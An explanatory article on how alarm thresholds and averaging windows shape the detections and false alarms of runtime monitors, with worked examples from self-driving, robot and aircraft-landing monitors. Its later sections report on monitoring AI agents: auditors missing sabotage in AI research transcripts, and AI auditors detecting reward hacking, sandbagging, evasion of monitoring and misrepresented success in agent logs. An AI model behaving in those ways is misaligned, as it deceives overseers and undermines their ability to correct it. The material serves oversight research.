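# How threshold and window length affect anomaly detection in the monitoring of learned systems

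## Scores, windows, thresholds and alarms

A learned system, such as a neural network that steers a car, a robot policy or a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. It can fail on input unlike its training data, and sometimes on ordinary input, often with no drop in its stated confidence. Engineers therefore run a second program, called a runtime monitor, alongside it. The monitor gives each observation an anomaly score, a number meant to rise when the system or its input departs from normal. It raises an alarm when the score, or an average of recent scores, passes a threshold. Factories have used control charts to monitor production lines in much the same way since the 1920s.

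Researchers have put far more work into the scores than into the thresholds. Yet a monitor with a good score and a poor threshold can still leave the system unsafe, as Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*

### From camera frame to response

SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, includes every step of the chain from score to alarm. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested it in a simulator where a neural network steers using images from a car-mounted camera, at roughly ten to thirteen frames a second.

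The observation is one camera frame. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code, has learned only from laps in normal conditions, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the frame $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$, over an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ high with $C$ colour channels:

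$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{c,i,j}-x'_{c,i,j}\right)^2$$

One odd frame hardly affects the driving but could set off an alarm, so SelfOracle averages the last $k$ scores and compares that average with a threshold. To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve over positive numbers) to the scores from normal driving and took the value that only a chosen small share of scores, say one in a hundred, would exceed. The threshold is based on single scores but applied to averages, which vary less, so the chosen share is only a rough guide to how often a driver would get false alarms.

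An alarm triggers a response, which in SelfOracle's case means that the driver takes over or an automatic routine brings the car to a safe state. The response needs as much thought as the alarm. For example, a drone whose object detector has become unreliable can land, but *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) warns that someone must also make sure it does not land on a busy road.

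The value of an alarm depends on what responses are available. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the full state of simulated robot arms at checkpoints along each attempt, then restarted from those checkpoints many times with different responses. One policy failed 66 times on one benchmark, and only 14 of those failures had any checkpoint from which carrying on had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery move as a second option raised the number to 34. When the only response is to stop and start again, a false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Under the paper's model of this trade-off, even if a detector caught every failure immediately, its resets would lose more than they saved once it interrupted more than 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts.

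### Hits, misses and false alarms

A run is one complete episode of operation, such as one drive or one attempt at a robot task. A failed run counts as a hit if the monitor raised an alarm and as a miss if it did not. An alarm during normal operation is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of failures for which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases for which it does.

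Timing also matters, because an alarm that comes after a crash is too late to help. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the detection time as the first step at which the score reaches the threshold, and the failure time as the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to step in. An early hit requires a detection time no later than the failure time. The lead time is the interval between the two, while the detection delay is the time from the start of the abnormal behaviour to the alarm. If fog closes in, the alarm sounds two seconds later and the car leaves the road four seconds after that, the detection delay is two seconds and the lead time is four.

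A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. One percent per run is one interrupted drive in a hundred, while one percent per step, at ten steps a second, is about six alarms a minute. Podolinsky and colleagues count false alarms per run, and Stocco and Calzana count them per stretch of 30 frames, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Unusual input and failed tasks

An anomaly is something unusual, but it is not always a failure, which is a task that goes wrong. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, give examples from robot workbenches: a fly on the table or a person walking past in the background is a harmless anomaly, while a dropped soldering iron or a spilled cup is a failure. A monitor that flags every anomaly can therefore raise many false alarms. When the researchers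 relabelled the harmless anomalies in a soldering task as normal, the share of normal frames that their anomaly detector correctly left unflagged fell by 23%. To address this, they pass each flagged frame to a vision-language model, which judges whether the anomaly threatens the task.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish "out of distribution" inputs, which are unlike the training data, from "out of model scope" inputs, which the particular model gets wrong. They simulated a flawless detector of unusual images by giving it the true labels. Even when the unusual images showed classes absent from the training data, which the classifier could not get right, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. When the images were unusual because of altered brightness,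 blur or pixelation, the detector also rejected many that the classifier had handled correctly.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a network that finds the runway in images for aircraft landing, and a monitor that checks whether each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within their usual ranges. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network was still right on about 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 94% of those correct cases. On 2,212 test images with no added corruption, the network was wrong on about 20%, and the monitor caught only a fifth of the errors.

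A threshold on an anomaly score sets how unusual the monitored data can get before someone is alerted. Whether it also catches failures depends on how closely unusual data and failures are correlated in that system. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to strengthen that correlation by requiring both unusual observations and high uncertainty in the robot's planned actions.

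### A worked monitor

A simplified monitor makes the effect of each setting easy to calculate. It produces ten scores a second. In normal operation each score is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When trouble starts, the mean rises by 1 and nothing else changes. The monitor averages the last $w$ scores and raises an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold $h$:

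$$\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} S_{t-i} > h, \qquad S_t \sim \begin{cases} N(0,1) & \text{in normal operation}\\ N(1,1) & \text{once trouble has started}\end{cases}$$

With $w=1$ there is no smoothing, and the two bell curves overlap heavily. A score exceeds 1 about 16% of the time in normal operation and 50% of the time after the change. With the threshold at 1, the monitor would therefore raise a false alarm every 6.3 steps on average, or about every 0.6 seconds, which is too often to be useful. After the change, it would take 2 steps on average to raise a true alarm. Statisticians call this mean number of steps until an alarm the average run length, where a "run" is a stretch of scores, not a drive or a robot task. A useful monitor needs a long average run length in normal operation and a short one after a change.

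Real scores are correlated. At the top speed in SelfOracle's simulator, 30 miles an hour, a car moves little more than a metre between frames, so neighbouring images and their scores are similar. Ten such scores carry less information than ten independent ones, so averaging them reduces noise less.

The scores are also skewed, with a longer tail on the high side, which matters for alarms. The gamma curve that Stocco and Calzana fitted to one set of scores has a shape parameter of 15, which is a fairly mild skew. Even so, if a threshold is set to leave 1% of scores above it, assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, about 2% will be above it. Rolland and colleagues found that thresholds from fitted normal distributions often did worse than ones that assume no particular shape, though they did as well or better on some tasks, where the scores happened to be close to normal.

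Normal scores can also shift during a run. Römer and colleagues report that theirs vary considerably and are often lowest at the start. *ReAP* (2026), which describes another failure monitor for robots, also argues against a single global threshold and uses one that changes with time. The worked monitor has neither shifting normal scores nor a changing threshold, so its results indicate the direction and rough size of effects but don't predict how any real system will perform.

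### Four meanings of "window"

The literature uses "window" for four different things, and Stocco and Calzana's experiment has all of them.

The *input span* is the stretch of observations used to compute one score. SelfOracle's autoencoders take a single frame, while a variant with a recurrent network predicts the current frame from several earlier ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives its scoring networks only the latest two steps of observations, to avoid overfitting to the history of a run.

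The *smoothing window* is the number of recent scores that the monitor combines before comparing the result with the threshold. Römer and colleagues add the scores instead of averaging them, and tried windows of 1 to 50 steps. Once the window is full, sums and averages give the same results, provided the threshold scales with the window length. Early in a run, the sum is smaller simply because there are fewer scores to add. A score can also be smoothed already, before the window is applied. For example, one monitor in the RESCUE experiments measures how jerkily an arm moves by averaging the changes between consecutive commands over 16 steps.

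The *counting span* is the period in which an alarm counts as a detection. Stocco and Calzana used a span of 30 frames, about three seconds, that ended 50 frames before the crash. The 50-frame gap, more than four seconds, represented the time needed to respond. The counting span is part of the evaluation, so a different span would change the reported detection rate even if the monitor stayed the same.

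Finally, the *calibration stretch* is the period of past operation that supplies the calibration data, the recorded scores used to set the threshold. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. A longer calibration stretch gives a steadier threshold without slowing the monitor once it is running, whereas a longer smoothing window can delay the alarm.

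### Why failure labels are scarce

A failure label records whether and when the system failed. With plenty of labels, setting a threshold is a routine matter of trying every candidate value, counting the hits and false alarms for each, and keeping the value with the best balance between them.

Few projects have examples of failures, because failures are rare in ordinary recordings. Stocco and Calzana could not use the existing public driving datasets because these contained no crashes and no cars leaving the road, so they added rain, fog, snow and nightfall to a simulator and built their own crash detector. Römer and colleagues note that staging failures on real hardware endangers the robot and its surroundings. It would also be impossible to stage every failure, since even a simple task can fail in many ways. When Xu and colleagues watched a single policy try to put a square on a peg, the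 square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at various tilts, or never left the table.

Dang and colleagues also point out that when developers know what a system will face, they typically add examples of it to the training data. The failures left for the monitor are therefore disproportionately ones that nobody foresaw, and a threshold tuned on known failures may work poorly on them.

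Labels are sometimes available. Podolinsky and colleagues annotated 3,180 robot episodes, and because their calibration data included failures, they could set a limit on missed detections as well as on false alarms. Calibration data from successful runs alone supports only the limit on false alarms. Römer and colleagues say that a guarantee about detecting failures would require failure data.

### What the records can stand for

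Without failure labels, a threshold has to come from records of past operation, and a great deal depends on what those records contain.

The best data for setting a threshold is a set of runs known to have succeeded. Robot tasks often provide such runs, because a person can see whether, for example, a rope has been folded, and expert demonstrations are normally successful. Rolland and colleagues use a few dozen at most. With these runs, conformal calibration can set the threshold from the ranks of past scores. This bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming that scores are normally distributed, as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

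Unlabelled records are harder to use, because some of them may be failures. A threshold set above every score in such a log is also above the scores of any failures in it, so it would not flag them. Carefully prepared data can contain failures too. Guérin and colleagues found that one of their image classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and most monitors treat training images as normal. When they removed the misclassified images before fitting a monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but an unsorted log from a working system could hold many more failures than a training set does.

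Records may also stop describing normal behaviour, for example when a robot gets a new task or a car gets a new camera. Dang and colleagues call it a strong assumption that runtime data mirror the training data, since monitors exist to guard against the unforeseen. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect of violating this assumption. On familiar tasks, every threshold their method certified met its targets for both false alarms and early detections. On tasks absent from the calibration data, between 40% and 86% of certified thresholds met the false-alarm target, depending on the setting, compared with between 0% and 21% for the other methods they tested.

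## How the threshold changes detections and false alarms

Lowering a threshold can only add alarms. Some detect failures that the monitor would have missed, and others are false alarms that interrupt normal operation. A better anomaly score gives more detections for each false alarm, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

### The curve and the area under it

The worked monitor makes the exchange easy to see. Without smoothing, its two rates per step at threshold $h$ are

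$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(h), \qquad \text{detection rate} = 1-\Phi(h-1),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$.

| Threshold $h$ | False alarms per step | Detections per step after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 26% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, called an operating point. The curve rises steeply from the left if the score separates abnormal from normal cases well, and is a straight diagonal if the score flags both equally often.

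Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the worked monitor, the difference between an abnormal and a normal draw has mean 1 and variance 2, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.76.$$

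This result does not depend on the threshold $h$. The AUROC is therefore useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it does not measure how a monitor performs in use. If an engineer added 10 to every score, the AUROC would still be 0.76, but a monitor with its threshold left at 2 would raise an alarm at almost every step.

AUROC also covers false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. False-alarm rates below 5% contribute at most 0.05 to the total, so two scores can have AUROCs that differ by only 0.05 even if one catches nearly every failure in that range and the other almost none. In the RESCUE experiments with robot arms, resets were no longer worthwhile once the false-alarm rate reached a few percent, so nearly all of the curve was irrelevant.

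*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests language models as monitors that read the record of an AI agent's work and judge whether the agent cheated or honestly failed. To meet the paper's main criterion, a monitor must have an AUROC of at least 0.70 and raise false alarms on at most 20% of honest failures. A monitor that ranks cases well can still fail the false-alarm requirement if its threshold is too low.

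The best operating point depends on how common trouble is and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of steps is abnormal, that a missed abnormal step costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and that a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$. For the worked monitor, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$h^{*} = \frac{1}{2} + \ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

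If 1% of steps are abnormal and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal threshold $h^{*}$ is 0.49, and the monitor flags 69% of abnormal steps and 31% of normal ones. If a miss is only ten times as bad, $h^{*}$ rises to 2.79, and the monitor flags 4% of abnormal steps and 0.3% of normal ones. The AUROC is 0.76 in both cases.

Without failure labels, an engineer usually knows neither $\pi$ nor the detection rate at any threshold. The engineer can estimate only the false-alarm rate from records of normal operation, so many monitors, including SelfOracle, use that rate to set the threshold.

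### SelfOracle's threshold and results

If $\varepsilon$ is the share of normal scores that Stocco and Calzana accept above the threshold, their fitted gamma distribution gives the threshold $\theta$ as

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of the distribution below $x$. They fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$ that make the recorded errors most probable. For one set of errors this gave $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$. The fitted mean is $\alpha/\beta$, about 0.038, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha}/\beta$, about 0.010.

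With those values, $\theta$ is about 0.056 for $\varepsilon = 5\%$, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%. Raising the threshold by only 36% therefore cuts the nominal false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, so a small error in the fitted tail can change the actual rate a great deal.

The argument for a gamma curve is that if the reconstruction error at each pixel is roughly normal, the sum of the squared errors is roughly gamma. But if the pixel errors were also independent and similar in size, the shape parameter would be half the number of pixel values. The driving networks used images of 66 by 200 pixels in three colours, which have 39,600 values, whereas a shape of 15 corresponds to only 30 independent values. The case for the gamma curve therefore depends on how well it matches the histogram of errors, which has the least evidence about the far tail, where the threshold lies.

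Stocco and Calzana tested the monitor by running three driving networks on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap simulations. One condition was the sunshine of the training data, and the other seven were made from night, rain, snow and fog. They divided the recordings into the counting spans described earlier, each 30 frames long. They labelled the span set aside for predicting each crash or departure from the road as anomalous and the other spans as normal, leaving out the 60 frames after each event, while the car recovered. They do not give $k$, the number of scores that the monitor averaged.

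The table combines the results for all three driving networks. The first five scores come from different versions of SelfOracle, and DeepRoad is an earlier method that compares each image's visual features with those of training images. "Normal" means false alarms in the training conditions, and "altered" means false alarms in the other seven conditions.

| Score | AUROC | Detected, $\varepsilon$ = 5% | Normal | Altered | Detected, $\varepsilon$ = 1% | Normal | Altered |
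|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 59.7% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
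| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

The VAE and the LSTM rank cases almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.915. But they detected very different shares of misbehaviours at the same $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the VAE detected 77% and the LSTM 10%. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the VAE detected 56% and the LSTM 3.5%.

Most of the gap comes from where the thresholds fell. The deep autoencoder at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ detected 55.9% of misbehaviours with 6.1% false alarms in altered conditions, and the VAE at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ detected the same share with 5.2%. The deep autoencoder at 1% and the LSTM at 5% both detected about 10%, with about 1% false alarms. These three scores seem to follow nearly the same curve of detections against false alarms, but the same nominal $\varepsilon$ put them at very different points on it. But DeepRoad detected only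 33% at 9.7% false alarms, while the simple autoencoder detected 72% at 10.6%, so a better threshold would not have closed that gap.

Stocco and Calzana take the low false-alarm rates in normal conditions as evidence that the gamma curve fits. For the VAE at $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the observed rate of 4.6% is close to the target. The LSTM had the same 5% target but raised no false alarms. Fewer false alarms are better for a driver, but a rate of zero also means that the threshold was too high for the target, which reduced the number of misbehaviours the LSTM detected.

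Even the close match is partly luck, because $\varepsilon$ applies to single frames while the reported rate applies to windows of 30. If frames were independent and the monitor did no averaging, a 5% chance of a false alarm per frame would produce at least one in 79% of windows. Averaging and the similarity of neighbouring frames both lower that figure, by amounts that depend on the score, so $\varepsilon$ and the reported rate need not agree.

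The choice of $\varepsilon$ limits false alarms only when conditions resemble those of the calibration data. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the VAE's false-alarm rate, measured on windows that no crash followed, rose from 4.6% to 11.9% in altered conditions. Rain raises the reconstruction error whether or not the car is about to leave the road.

The 11.9% also leaves out repeated alarms. Once a false alarm had started a recovery, Stocco and Calzana excluded the false-alarm windows directly after it, since they would have had no further effect. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at $\varepsilon = 1\%$, so its count of 16,242 normal windows in altered conditions is the full number. The VAE at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ raised no alarm in 7,622 of those windows. By that count it was in alarm for about 53% of them, so the 11.9% is better read as a measure of separate interruptions.

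Quoting a detection rate from one threshold and a false-alarm rate from another makes a monitor look better than it is. The introduction to the SelfOracle paper pairs a 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions. In the paper's results, the detection rate was 77% at $\varepsilon = 5\%$, where the false-alarm rate was 4.6%. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the false-alarm rate was 0.2%, but the detection rate was only 56%.

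### A different confidence level for each score

Later work on the same simulator produced better scores and more evidence that no single $\varepsilon$ suits all scores. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with monitors that use the internal workings of the driving network. One of them, the deep ensemble, trains several copies of the network from different random starts and measures how much their steering angles disagree. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its steering varies. ThirdEye, an older monitor, computes its score from maps of the parts of the image the network attends to.

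The test contained 265 failures, which came from severe weather or darkness, milder weather, or deliberately flawed driving networks in ordinary sunshine. The researchers took the highest score in each window instead of the average and fitted the gamma curve to those window scores, so the threshold was in the same unit as the score it applied to. They tried five confidence levels ($1-\varepsilon$) from 0.95 to 0.99999.

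The paper then reports each monitor's results at the level where it performed best. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of failure and over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. Precision is the share of alarms that are true.

| Monitor | Confidence level | Precision | Detected | $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 0.999 | 96% | 94% | 94% |
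| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.999 | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 0.99 | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 0.99 | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 0.95 | 24% | 88% | 66% |

The best $\varepsilon$ ranged from 5% for ThirdEye to 0.1% for the ensembles, a factor of fifty. Grewal and colleagues judged "best" by the $F_3$ score, which combines precision $P$ and detection rate $R$ with much more weight on detection:

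$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P+R}$$

The gamma threshold needs only data from normal driving, but the researchers chose its confidence level using the same labelled failures on which they reported their results. A team without labels would have to guess the level, and its results would probably be somewhat worse than those in the table. The ensembles performed well at all five levels, so a poor guess would make little difference for them. Monte Carlo dropout did worse at levels above 0.99.

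That tolerance is a practical advantage of a score that separates normal and failing cases widely. If the gap between the two groups is large, many thresholds fall inside it. When the groups overlap heavily, as in the worked monitor, every change of threshold noticeably reduces detections or increases false alarms.

Methods with similar $F_3$ scores can differ in how many failures they catch and how many of their alarms are false, and which method is better for an operator depends on what happens after an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout and SelfOracle scored 76% and 75%. Monte Carlo dropout caught more failures (92%, compared with 79% for SelfOracle), but a larger share of its alarms were false (63%, compared with 40%).

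The averages also hide SelfOracle's weak results on the flawed networks in sunshine, where it caught only 57% of failures, with 65% precision. No threshold would fix this, because the camera images were normal and an autoencoder that sees only the images has little to detect. The five-network ensemble caught 92% of these failures.

### Rates per step, per window and per run

A threshold that sounds strict per step can be loose per run. If each step has a false-alarm probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of $n$ steps is

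$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the monitor in the worked example, a threshold of 3.09 gives a false alarm on an average of one step in 1,000. A 600-step run lasts one minute and has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Over an hour, the monitor would produce 36 false alarms on average.

To hold the chance to 5% per run, the monitor needs a per-step rate of

$$p = 1-0.95^{1/600} \approx 0.0000855,$$

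or about one in 11,700. That moves the threshold from 3.09 to about 3.76. The difference looks small, but it has a large effect on detection. After the change, the probability of an alarm at any one step falls from 1.8% to 0.3%. If trouble lasts six seconds before the failure, the monitor catches it 67% of the time at the lower threshold and 16% of the time at the higher one.

Real steps are correlated, so false alarms cluster in fewer runs and the formula overstates the risk per run, sometimes by a lot. Without an assumption about the correlation, the per-step rate gives only an upper limit on that risk of $np$, which is 60% here. An engineer who needs a rate per run can avoid the conversion by recording the highest score in each normal run and setting the threshold from those highest scores.

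*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports both kinds of threshold on real roads. Wang and Zhou studied episodes of up to three seconds in which a car's driver-assistance system was controlling its speed while the gap to the vehicle ahead was closing. Every quarter of a second, a statistical model estimated the chance that the system would disengage within the next quarter-second. The model's inputs included how fast the gap was closing relative to the gap's size, and whether it was closing faster than a typical human driver would have allowed.

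A disengagement usually means that the driver has stepped in, so it is a useful stand-in for a failure label, but it doesn't prove that the system was failing. Unlike SelfOracle, the model learned from labelled disengagements. Wang and Zhou set the thresholds using one group of drivers' episodes in which the system stayed on, then tested the thresholds on other drivers.

With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per quarter-second interval, the observed rate was 5.3% per interval and 10.0% per episode. The alarms caught 176 of 308 disengagements (57.1%). Episodes averaged nine intervals. If the intervals had been independent, a 5.3% rate would have produced a false alarm in about 39% of nine-interval episodes. The observed 10.0% is about what two independent intervals would give, so neighbouring scores were strongly correlated.

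Wang and Zhou also set thresholds on the highest score in each episode:

| Target false-alarm rate per window | Observed | Disengagements detected | Detected at least 1 second early | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% | 1.00 s |
| 5% | 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% | 1.25 s |
| 10% | 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% | 1.25 s |

In the same study, a "5% false-alarm rate" refers to two different thresholds for the same model. At 5% per interval, the detection rate is 57.1%, and at 5% per window, it is 48.0%. A reader who overlooked the units might attribute the difference in detection to a better model rather than a different threshold.

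The median lead time hardly changes between thresholds, because it includes only the disengagements that the monitor caught. The share of all disengagements caught at least a second early nearly doubles from the strictest threshold to the loosest. Even at the loosest, more than three in five disengagements had no alarm a full second ahead.

None of these figures gives a rate per hour of driving. The study sampled short episodes in which a gap was closing, and Wang and Zhou note that measuring false alarms per hour would require continuous recordings. SelfOracle's windows came from whole laps, so its hourly rate can be roughly estimated. At three seconds per window there are 1,200 windows in an hour, so the VAE's 4.6% false-alarm rate at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ would mean up to 55 interruptions an hour in the sunny conditions best represented in its training data. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$ there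 would be two or three.

### When failures are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false, because normal runs usually far outnumber failures. At a fixed threshold, a monitor might detect 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 5% of normal runs. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs are failures, it raises 900 true alarms and 450 false ones. If 100 are failures, it raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. If ten are failures, it raises nine true alarms and about 500 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are false.

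The general formula, with $\pi$ now the share of runs that fail, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

SelfOracle's results show this effect. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the VAE detected 81% of misbehaviours with the driving network Chauffeur and 76% with another, DAVE-2. It also had fewer false alarms with Chauffeur, in 9.6% of normal windows in altered conditions against 13.4% with DAVE-2. Yet only 20% of its alarms with Chauffeur were true, compared with 33% with DAVE-2, because Chauffeur misbehaved less often. About 1.4% of Chauffeur's windows came before a misbehaviour, against 4.4% of DAVE-2's. When a system misbehaves less often, a smaller share of its monitor's alarms are true, unless the threshold rises or the score improves.

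Precision measured in a test with many failures does not apply to ordinary operation. At Wang and Zhou's 5% target per window, 148 alarms were true and 67 were false, a precision of 69%. The test sampled at most two uneventful episodes for each disengagement. Uneventful episodes are much more common on the road, so precision would be lower there.

When a score separates anomalies from normal cases poorly, lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also raises many more false alarms. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes auditors who spent 90 minutes on each record of AI research work, then estimated the probability that it contained sabotage. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Flagging every record rated 54% or higher caught 51% of the sabotage and falsely flagged 31% of the honest work. Lowering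 the threshold to 30% caught 82% of the sabotage but falsely flagged 73% of the honest work.

At the 54% cut-off, a sabotaged record was only about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. If 1% of real records contained sabotage, about 1.6% of the records flagged at that cut-off would contain it, compared with 1.1% of those flagged at the 30% cut-off. Reviewers following up the flags would therefore spend nearly all their time on honest work.

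AI auditors rank such records much better, but there is also much more material. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated AI agents involved in a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 delegating much of the reading to AI.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as auditors on agent logs that METR's reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so the detection rate for spontaneous sandbagging could be higher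 or lower.

In practice, the number of false alarms would depend on how common misbehaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Hall and Thompson tested different behaviours, but these figures give a realistic base rate.

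If one such behaviour occurred in 2% of the 8,600 sessions, there would be 172 real cases. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would falsely flag 421 of the other 8,428 sessions. Even if it caught every real case, 71% of its flags would be false. If it caught 80% of them, 75% of its flags would be false. An auditor that caught every real case would need a false-alarm rate of about 2% for half of its flags to be correct, or about 0.1% if the behaviour occurred in one session in 1,000.

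Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case where that is essential, but could be very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate doesn't require anyone to know which flags are real. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of all logs, the share that truly contain misbehaviour is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

With 80% detection and 5% false alarms, for example, flagging 6.5% of logs would imply that 2% contain misbehaviour. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6%, the auditor would flag about 7.5% of the logs and, still assuming 5%, would estimate that 3.3% contain misbehaviour instead of 2%. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured on hand-checked logs like those under audit.

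## How the window length changes detections and false alarms

When the monitor in the worked example tests each score on its own, it catches few abnormal steps unless it also raises many false alarms. Averaging recent scores can greatly increase detections without adding false alarms. However, an average takes time to respond, which delays detection, and a window long enough to reveal a faint problem can be too long to detect a brief one.

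### Less noise, more delay

The average of $w$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{w}$. To keep the same false-alarm rate per step, the threshold has to fall as the window grows:

$$h_w = \frac{z}{\sqrt{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the threshold that gives the chosen false-alarm rate on single scores. For one false alarm in 1,000 steps, $z$ is 3.09. A 25-step average has a fifth of the noise of a single score, so its threshold is 0.62.

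Suppose that trouble raises the mean score by $\delta$. After $k$ steps, the window holds $k$ abnormal scores and $w-k$ normal ones, so its expected average is $k\delta/w$. That reaches the threshold when

$$k = \frac{z\sqrt{w}}{\delta}, \qquad \text{provided that } w \ge \left(\frac{z}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The condition is needed because a window cannot hold more than $w$ abnormal scores. In a shorter window, the expected average stays below the threshold even when every score is abnormal. At the crossing point, the average is as likely to be above the threshold as below it, so the probability that the monitor has raised an alarm by then is at least one half.

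The table uses $z = 3.09$ throughout. "In alarm" is the share of steps with an alarm once the window contains only abnormal scores, and "crossing" is the number of steps until the expected average reaches the threshold.

| Window | Threshold | In alarm, $\delta=0.5$ | Crossing | In alarm, $\delta=1$ | Crossing | In alarm, $\delta=2$ | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 0.5% | never | 1.8% | never | 14% | never |
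| 4 | 1.55 | 1.8% | never | 14% | never | 82% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 6.6% | never | 53% | 10 | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 53% | 40 | over 99.9% | 20 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 97% | 62 | over 99.9% | 31 | over 99.9% | 16 |

The minimum window is about 38 steps for a rise of 0.5, 10 steps for a rise of 1 and 3 steps for a rise of 2. Halving the rise makes the minimum about four times as long. Above the minimum, making the window four times as long doubles the crossing time.

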